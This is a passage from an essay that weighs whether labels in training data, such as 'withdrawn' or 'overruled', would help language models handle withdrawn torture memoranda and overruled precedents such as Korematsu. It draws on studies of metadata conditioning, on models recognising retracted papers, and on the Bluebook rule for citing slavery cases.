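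Allen-Zhu and Li's results also support labelling good documents as well as bad ones. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell to a twentieth. When every useful biography began with the same special token, capacity fell only by half, although nothing told the models that the token marked valuable text. However, the junk was not false or outdated. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a text's usefulness in this experiment depended on how often its subject appeared, so the result concerns memory more than trust.

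When Gao and colleagues replaced each website name used as a label with a random string, their model's average score stayed at 56.7. They concluded that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents. If treatment labels worked the same way, a model might learn to group the torture memos with *Plessy* and other labelled texts without learning what "withdrawn" means.

The label that speeds up training most may not be the best one for steering a model. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses helped a model's predictions improve faster. Fan and colleagues, summarizing that paper, report that topic and format labels gave better control over the model's output than addresses did. Their own results are about general ability, so they are only indirect evidence against a simple red flag. A plain "withdrawn" label could still help with steering even if it didn't improve a model's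 test scores.

### Retracted papers

Retracted scientific papers resemble withdrawn memoranda in that copies stay in circulation, often without the retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

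The models very rarely made the opposite error. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they made 55 false claims of retraction when they received the full text and 28 when they received only the title and abstract. They almost always assumed that a paper was still valid, which is true of most papers but not of the retracted ones that matter here.

Thelwall's study tested only whether models could identify a paper's status, and he did not add any labels. It is also unclear how many copies in the models' training data had a retraction notice. The results show that models can fail to identify even prominent retractions when corrections circulate in the ordinary way, but not how much a consistent label would help. The Standards memorandum is far more famous than most scientific papers, so models probably identify its status more reliably, but the same may not be true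 of Ashcroft's letter of July 2004 or the confinement opinion of August 2006.

Models may also give official documents extra weight. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting claims in the prompts of 13 open-weight models and varied the stated source. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference.

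Both findings could work against a treatment label. A withdrawn OLC opinion still has the Justice Department's name at the top, while much of the criticism comes from private authors. If repetition has the same effect in training as it had in these prompts, a single labelled copy could influence the model less than many unlabelled quotations of the same passage.

### What a test on overruled law would need

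The existing tests on overruled law measure what models already know or can read in the prompt, not what they learn from labels. Dahl and colleagues tested existing knowledge by asking models for the year a case was overruled, while Zhang and colleagues asked questions that models could answer from the prompt.

The table lists the outcome that each experiment came closest to measuring.

| Experiment | Label in the training data | Closest outcome |
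|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Code for the source | Steering, shown in samples |
| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" or "bad" before each sentence | Steering |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | Statement of the fact | Steering |
| Gao and colleagues | Website name | Steering; only general ability without the label |
| Higuchi and colleagues | Grammatical rules | None of the three: accuracy with and without labels |
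| Fan and colleagues; *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Web address, quality or topic | Mostly general ability, with some steering in the earlier study |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Token on useful texts | None of the three: number of facts stored |
| Maini and colleagues | Tag inside unsafe passages | Default avoidance of harmful answers |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random string for reliability | Default avoidance, with a partial check of status knowledge |
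| *Taken out of context* | Name of a news source | Default avoidance |
| *Believe It or Not* | None, but documents varied in apparent credibility | Default avoidance, which was weak |
| Thelwall; Dahl and colleagues | None added | Status knowledge |

A direct test would be fairly cheap for this kind of research. Zhang and colleagues' 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases would be a start, but many of these cases already appear in models' pretraining data. A researcher could instead write several thousand fictional opinions, along with later opinions that overrule some of them. The researcher would then train two copies of a model with at least a few billion parameters on these opinions, one with treatment labels and one without. Both training sets would include the overruling opinions, so any difference between the copies would come from the labels.

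She would then ask each copy whether an opinion was still good law, and ask it the same legal question with and without an "in force" label. Some questions should concern opinions that were never overruled, because otherwise a model that avoided every old opinion would look like a success. Others should restate an overruled argument in new words without naming the opinion, since a user who wants to justify torture may never mention the Standards memorandum.

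## What legal validity does not say about a torture text

A model that passed such a test would have learned only how to handle a text's legal status. Even if every treatment label in the corpus were accurate and the model used each one as its developer intended, the model could still reach bad conclusions about torture, because a text's legal status doesn't determine whether the text is right.

### Overruled protections

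The Supreme Court has overruled both *Plessy* and *Roe*. The *Dobbs* majority compared the two cases and called both egregiously wrong. The dissenters objected that the Court was taking away a right it had recognized for almost fifty years. An "overruled" label is accurate on either view, since it records only what the Court did.

A model that learned to discount the arguments in overruled texts would therefore discount abandoned protections as readily as abandoned permissions. A model might also learn very little from the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model ignored a tag that was right only half the time, and writers disagree about *Roe* far more than about *Plessy*. If many overruled cases still have defenders in the corpus, the label is a weak guide to which arguments the model should discount.

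The same could happen with torture. The Israeli ruling of 1999 left parliament free, within limits, to give the security agency wider powers. If parliament authorized a method the court had banned, a labeller would have to mark that part of the ruling "superseded" and the new statute "in force". Both labels would be correct, and a model that relied on the text in force would follow the statute.

A bad decision can also contain a good rule. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld an army order that excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Yet Justice Hugo Black began the Court's opinion by calling legal restrictions on a single racial group "immediately suspect" and requiring courts to give them "the most rigid scrutiny". In *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster*, Muller identifies this as the first appearance of strict scrutiny, the test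 that American courts later used against racial discrimination. Black then accepted every claim the army made about the need for the order. A model that discounted the whole opinion would reject the test along with Black's misuse of it.

### A permission with an end date

The label on the Standards memorandum would give June 2004 as the date of its withdrawal. The memorandum was OLC's position for the 22 months before that, but a reader could also infer from the label that it was sound during that time. Throughout that period, Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture ruled out any justification for an interrogation that amounted to torture.

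A dated label cannot show that a text was wrong from the start. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

A text's legal status also depends on who holds office. OLC can restore an opinion it has withdrawn, and a president can revoke an executive order. If a future head of OLC reinstated the Standards memorandum, a well-kept database would change its entry to "in force". The more efficient the labelling system, the sooner models trained on its labels would treat the organ-failure definition as current.

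Officials have considered reviving discredited law before. Muller reports that soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior Justice Department lawyers debated using *Korematsu* to support racial profiling at airports. The Supreme Court had not based a judgment on the case's reasoning in more than half a century, but it had not overruled the case.

A developer could guard against this by adding a second sentence to the label: "OLC has reinstated this opinion, but the Convention against Torture still allows no exceptions." That would improve the label and help users outside the United States, to whom OLC's views are of little legal interest. But the addition still only states which law is in force. A model that rejects torture only because a treaty forbids it could not answer someone who asks whether the treaty is right. It would have to learn an answer from other texts, such as Luban's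 account of the institutions torture requires or Waldron's argument about brutality in law.

### *Korematsu* before and after 2018

American institutions repudiated *Korematsu* many times before the Supreme Court did. Muller lists a critic who called it "a disaster" in 1945, a congressional commission that condemned it in the 1980s, and a federal judge who threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. President Bill Clinton gave Korematsu the Medal of Freedom in 1998. In 2011 the acting solicitor general, Neal Katyal, admitted that his office had deceived the Court in the wartime cases.

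None of this changed the precedent. The 1983 ruling came from a trial court, which could cancel the conviction but not overrule the Supreme Court's opinion. According to WRAL's *Notorious Court Ruling on Japanese Internment Is Finally Tossed Out*, *Korematsu* remained law because no case gave the justices a good opportunity to overrule it. Until June 2018, the accurate label for one of the most widely condemned decisions in American law would have been "not overruled".

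Counting citations would have helped only a little. According to *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* (2019), some courts and scholars cited *Korematsu* as authority for deferring to the government on national security, while others cited it as a warning. In 1971 a federal appeals court relied on the case for the point that the government may place reasonable limits on freedom to travel.

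In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court upheld President Donald Trump's restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent compared the majority's reasoning to *Korematsu*. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the comparison was wrong and that *Korematsu* had "no place in law under the Constitution". Westlaw then gave *Korematsu* a red flag, which Patrice (2018) reported with muted approval in *Picture of the Day*.

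Commentators disagree about whether the flag was right. Open Casebook's *Did Trump v. Hawaii overrule Korematsu?* quotes Lyle Denniston, who has covered the Court since 1958, as saying that the majority did not overrule *Korematsu*, partly because neither side had asked it to. Muller thinks it did, and his best evidence is that Sotomayor, who had good reason to deny it, wrote that the Court was "finally overruling" the case. Katyal, who had represented Hawaii, argues in an article also called *Trump v. Hawaii* that the Court overturned *Korematsu* and revived its reasoning in the same opinion. Muller's reading seems the most natural one for a citator, but an editor still had to choose between these readings.

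Roberts also gave very little explanation. He wrote that moving citizens to concentration camps "solely and explicitly on the basis of race" was beyond the president's authority. Bunk, a history website, points out that the camps also held noncitizens, whom Roberts does not mention. Muller objects that Roberts named the wrong error. He thinks the Court went wrong in 1944 by promising rigid scrutiny and then accepting an order that removed orphans, hospital patients and serving soldiers of Japanese ancestry, while leaving citizens of German and Italian ancestry at home. If the order's only fault was that it exceeded presidential power, Congress could presumably pass the same order as a statute.

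The reason given for a repudiation would matter just as much for torture. If a court rejected the 2002 argument about wartime powers solely because a president cannot override an act of Congress, the Standards memorandum would deserve a red flag, but the ruling would not stop Congress from authorizing the same methods by statute. Barron's notices cancelled five opinions without giving legal reasons, so a later government could learn even less from them about what to avoid.

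### Arguments without a flag

Much of the reasoning in *Korematsu* came from *Hirabayashi v. United States*, in which the Court had unanimously upheld a night-time curfew on people of Japanese ancestry eighteen months earlier. Justice Black wrote that he was applying the principles of *Hirabayashi*, and he adopted its claims about the danger of invasion and sabotage. Chief Justice Roberts did not mention *Hirabayashi* when he rejected *Korematsu*.

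Lawyers still cite *Hirabayashi*. Muller found that Justice Clarence Thomas cited it in a 2004 dissent to support deference to the executive's findings of fact, and that Defense Department lawyers cited it at Guantánamo Bay in June 2018, the month the Court decided *Trump v. Hawaii*. KeyCite's Overruling Risk icon would not flag it, because the icon marks cases that rely on an overruled decision, and here the overruled decision, *Korematsu*, relied on *Hirabayashi*. Muller argues that both opinions contain the same mistake, but he accepts that the Court has to overrule *Hirabayashi* expressly.

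The main arguments in the torture memos also draw on sources that nobody has repealed or overruled: the health-benefit laws behind the organ-failure comparison, the torture statute's requirement of specific intent, and the general criminal defence of necessity. A government lawyer could build a new memorandum from these sources without citing any withdrawn opinion. The new memorandum would have no negative history on the day she signed it, however closely it resembled the 2002 memorandum.

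One response would be to extend a label from a case to the cases that cite it, and then to the cases that cite those. *The Precedential Weight of Slavery* (Simard, 2023) estimates from a sample that 18% of all published American decisions are slavery cases, cite one, or cite a case that cites one. A model would learn very little about any one opinion from a label applied to nearly a fifth of case law.

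Yet some of those distant connections are important. In *Townshend v. Townshend* (1848), a Maryland court struck down a will that would have freed the people John Townshend had enslaved. He believed that God would punish him if he did not free them, and his relatives called this a delusion. The case helped establish the "insane delusion" rule, which American courts still use to invalidate wills. Simard thinks fear of free Black people probably influenced the judges. A modern opinion can apply the rule while citing only twentieth-century cases, so a mark on *Townshend* would not appear on that opinion.

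Software could instead search for the argument, however the writer words it. For example, a program might be trained to recognize a definition of severe pain that excludes almost everything short of death. But the label would then be based on someone's view that the argument is bad, and it would be applied to texts that no court or office has considered, so it would no longer be modelled on a treatment flag.

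### A label that says more than "withdrawn"

A supporter of treatment labels can accept all this and reply that a label can cover more than legal status. The header on the Zubaydah opinion could add that OLC approved waterboarding in it, that OLC relied on assurances from the agency that wanted to use the technique, and that the Convention allows no exception for emergencies. Maini and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support, since explanations and examples of refusals did more than warning tags to stop models from helping with harmful requests.

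American lawyers have tried a modest version of such a label. In *Citing Slavery* (2020), Simard complained that neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis flagged slavery cases as questionable precedent. Courts did not mention the slavery context in 80% of the modern citations he found. He asked for a mark in the databases, a public acknowledgement by the courts, and a new rule in the Bluebook, the main American guide to legal citation.

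*Bluebook* Rule 10.7.1(d) was the only proposal that had been adopted by the time Ziff (2023) reviewed them in *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bluebook Revises Rule for Citing Cases Involving Enslaved Persons* (2021) describes it as a rare change between editions. The rule requires writers to add "(enslaved party)" after a case in which an enslaved person was a party, and "(enslaved person at issue)" if the dispute was about an enslaved person who was not a party. Other cases involving enslaved people need a suitable description.

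The Bluebook's example is *Dred Scott*. The citation includes "(enslaved party)" and then states that a constitutional amendment superseded the decision. The two annotations are separate because the first records that a party was enslaved and the second records the decision's legal status. The first would be just as accurate if *Dred Scott* were still law.

The slavery label therefore avoids one weakness of a citator flag, since it stays on a case that nobody has overruled. But it records a fact about the dispute, not which side the court took. The law professors Will Baude and Stephen Sachs, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Citing Slavery in the BlueBook*, point out that *Dred Scott* gets the same label as *Somerset v. Stewart*, in which an English court declared slavery unlawful. Slavery precedents can also support a claim of rights. In 2016, according to The Daily Record (2025), three dissenting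 judges in Iowa cited the right to counsel of people seized as fugitive slaves to argue that a man arrested for drunk driving should be able to see his lawyer in private.

A label reading "torture at issue" would have the same defect. It would apply to the Standards memorandum, the opinion that replaced it, and the Israeli ruling that banned the agency's methods. A model would learn only that the three share a subject. To learn more, it would need a label for what each text allows, and a labeller can't determine that with a keyword search.

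Even the factual label takes work to produce. Michigan Public's *Slave cases are still cited as good law across the U.S* (2023) describes how Simard's students search commercial databases for any mention of slavery, then read each case in full and record the details. They find the later cases that cite each one through the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's digital collection of court decisions. Auslander's *CAP Metadata Feature Design Brief* takes their database as a model for adding metadata to that collection, which would bring this kind of label closer to a training corpus. Simard's article in The Conversation, *US laws created during slavery are still on the books*, reports that his team had identified more than 12,000 slavery cases and more than 40,000 cases that cite them.

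### What the slavery label changed

By June 2023, about two years after the rule appeared, Simard had counted some 70 secondary sources and four judges using the new words. It is hard to say how many would count as success. His first search found just over 300 modern judicial citations of slavery cases across 35 years, about nine a year, so four judges may not be a trivial share. But that search was incomplete, and he later wrote in The Conversation that the vast majority of judges still did not acknowledge the slavery context.

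The rule's position in the book partly explains this. The Bluebook has one set of rules for academic journals and a shorter set for practising lawyers and judges, and the editors put the slavery rule only in the academic set. Ziff calls this backward, because a judge's citation, unlike a law professor's, can decide someone's case. Any court could impose the rule on the lawyers who appear before it, and he recommends that courts do so. The preface to the latest edition, *Twenty-Second Edition Information*, does not list the rule among the most noteworthy changes, so the editors have probably left it where it was.

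The best evidence that this kind of context matters comes from a case decided before the rule existed. In 1910 Colonel Charles Johnson lent a collection of documents to a North Carolina state commission and kept the right to take it back. When his descendants asked for it about a century later, the state refused, arguing that the loan had ended when Johnson died and that the documents had then become state property. The state relied almost entirely on *Largent v. Berry*, an 1856 decision about property that a father-in-law had handed over during his lifetime.

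The property in *Largent* was an enslaved person. The state's lawyers mentioned this in their brief but saw no significance in it. In 2012, however, the appeals court held that *Largent* reflected special rules on giving enslaved people to one's children and had no bearing on ordinary loans. The slavery context therefore made the precedent distasteful and also showed that it did not apply.

Another North Carolina court missed the context of a decision it quoted. In 2004 the state's supreme court quoted an 1852 decision on fair dealing "between man and man" and changed the words to "between [persons]", but did not mention that the parties in 1852 had been fighting over the ownership of a woman.

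These two cases support labels that give a text's background, but they also show that the benefit depends on what the reader does with it. The judges in 2012 could already learn from the state's brief what the words "(enslaved person at issue)" would have told them, and they still had to work out why it mattered. A model has to do the same with a training label that only identifies a memorandum as being about torture, whereas a label that explains how the definition was narrowed gives it part of the answer.

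A label that takes effort to add can also change which texts people use. Ziff expects some lawyers to cite a newer case to avoid the trouble of adding the parenthetical, and he welcomes this. Baude and Sachs predicted that scholars would do much the same, but thought this would hide the past, because writers would stop tracing their authorities to before 1865. A developer who had to write a careful moral history for each permissive torture text might likewise delete the texts instead.

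### Whose judgment the label records

Baude and Sachs mainly object that the rule confuses legal authority with moral authority. Lawyers usually cite *Wiscart v. Dauchy*, for example, on how cases reach the Supreme Court. The property in dispute included human beings, but that does not weaken the decision's authority on appeals. A warning beside it suggests a legal weakness that no court has found. Baude and Sachs also argue that a style guide edited by students should not settle arguments about law and morality. Josh Blackman, who also blogs at The Volokh Conspiracy, goes further and describes citation manuals in general as "systems of control".

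The objection also applies to training labels, where the annotator might be a company that answers to no court or voter. It is strongest against a label that contradicts a standing judgment. An annotator who wrote "this case is about torture" above *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, which held in 1978 that the five techniques were not torture, would be overruling the court in the training data. She could avoid this by adding the UK Supreme Court's 2021 remark that the techniques would probably count as torture today.

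The objection has much less force against a label on the OLC opinions. Government lawyers both wrote and cancelled those opinions. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Husayn (Abu Zubaydah) v. Poland* and *Al Nashiri v. Poland* that the CIA's treatment of the two men was torture, so an annotator who said the same would be repeating a court's finding. On presidential power, the annotator could cite OLC itself. Its December 2004 opinion did not address the question, but in a memorandum of 15 January 2009 Bradbury stated that the claim that Congress cannot regulate the interrogation of enemy combatants did not reflect the office's views.

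Labelling only legal status would still require the annotator's judgment. When Westlaw put a red flag on *Korematsu*, it decided a question of legal status on which a veteran court reporter and several law professors disagree. Courts also sometimes apply moral labels themselves. Baude and Sachs mention that Missouri's supreme court has forbidden lawyers to cite one of its old decisions on how the legislature must frame its bills, because that decision had upheld school segregation.

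Baude and Sachs quote the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who wrote about a case from Nazi Germany that "the thing to do with a moral quandary is not to hide it". Hart wanted lawyers to be able to say that a rule was both valid law and evil. This is a good argument against calling a memorandum "invalid" merely because it is repugnant, but a weaker one against a label that records legal status and moral criticism separately, since that label would make the distinction Hart wanted.

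The moral part of the label is safer if it reports who made a criticism. Anyone can check that the Committee Against Torture says no emergency can justify torture, whereas "this argument is indefensible" is the annotator's opinion. The label still isn't neutral, because the annotator chooses whom to quote, and Dershowitz or Bagaric and Clarke would choose differently. That choice is easier to defend for torture than for most moral questions, because the prohibition is law and its critics are arguing to change it.

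Baude and Sachs also worry that if writers mark slavery and nothing else, readers may assume the unmarked cases are morally unproblematic and become complacent about evils that few people have noticed yet. Attribution doesn't solve this problem. Training on such labels might have a similar effect on a model. If a developer put moral warnings on the well-known OLC opinions but not on *Leon v. Wainwright*, its remark about reasonable force in a Miami parking lot could look more acceptable by comparison. Nobody seems to have tested this. Labelling such opinions "not reviewed for moral content" would at least avoid implying that somebody had read and approved of them.

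The biggest difference between a footnote and a training label is that readers can see the footnote. Someone who sees "(enslaved party)" in an article can look up the case and decide that the words are irrelevant. A person who asks a language model about interrogation never sees the headers that shaped its answer. A developer who adds moral criticism to those headers should publish them, with the source of each criticism, so that lawyers and historians can find the ones they think are wrong.
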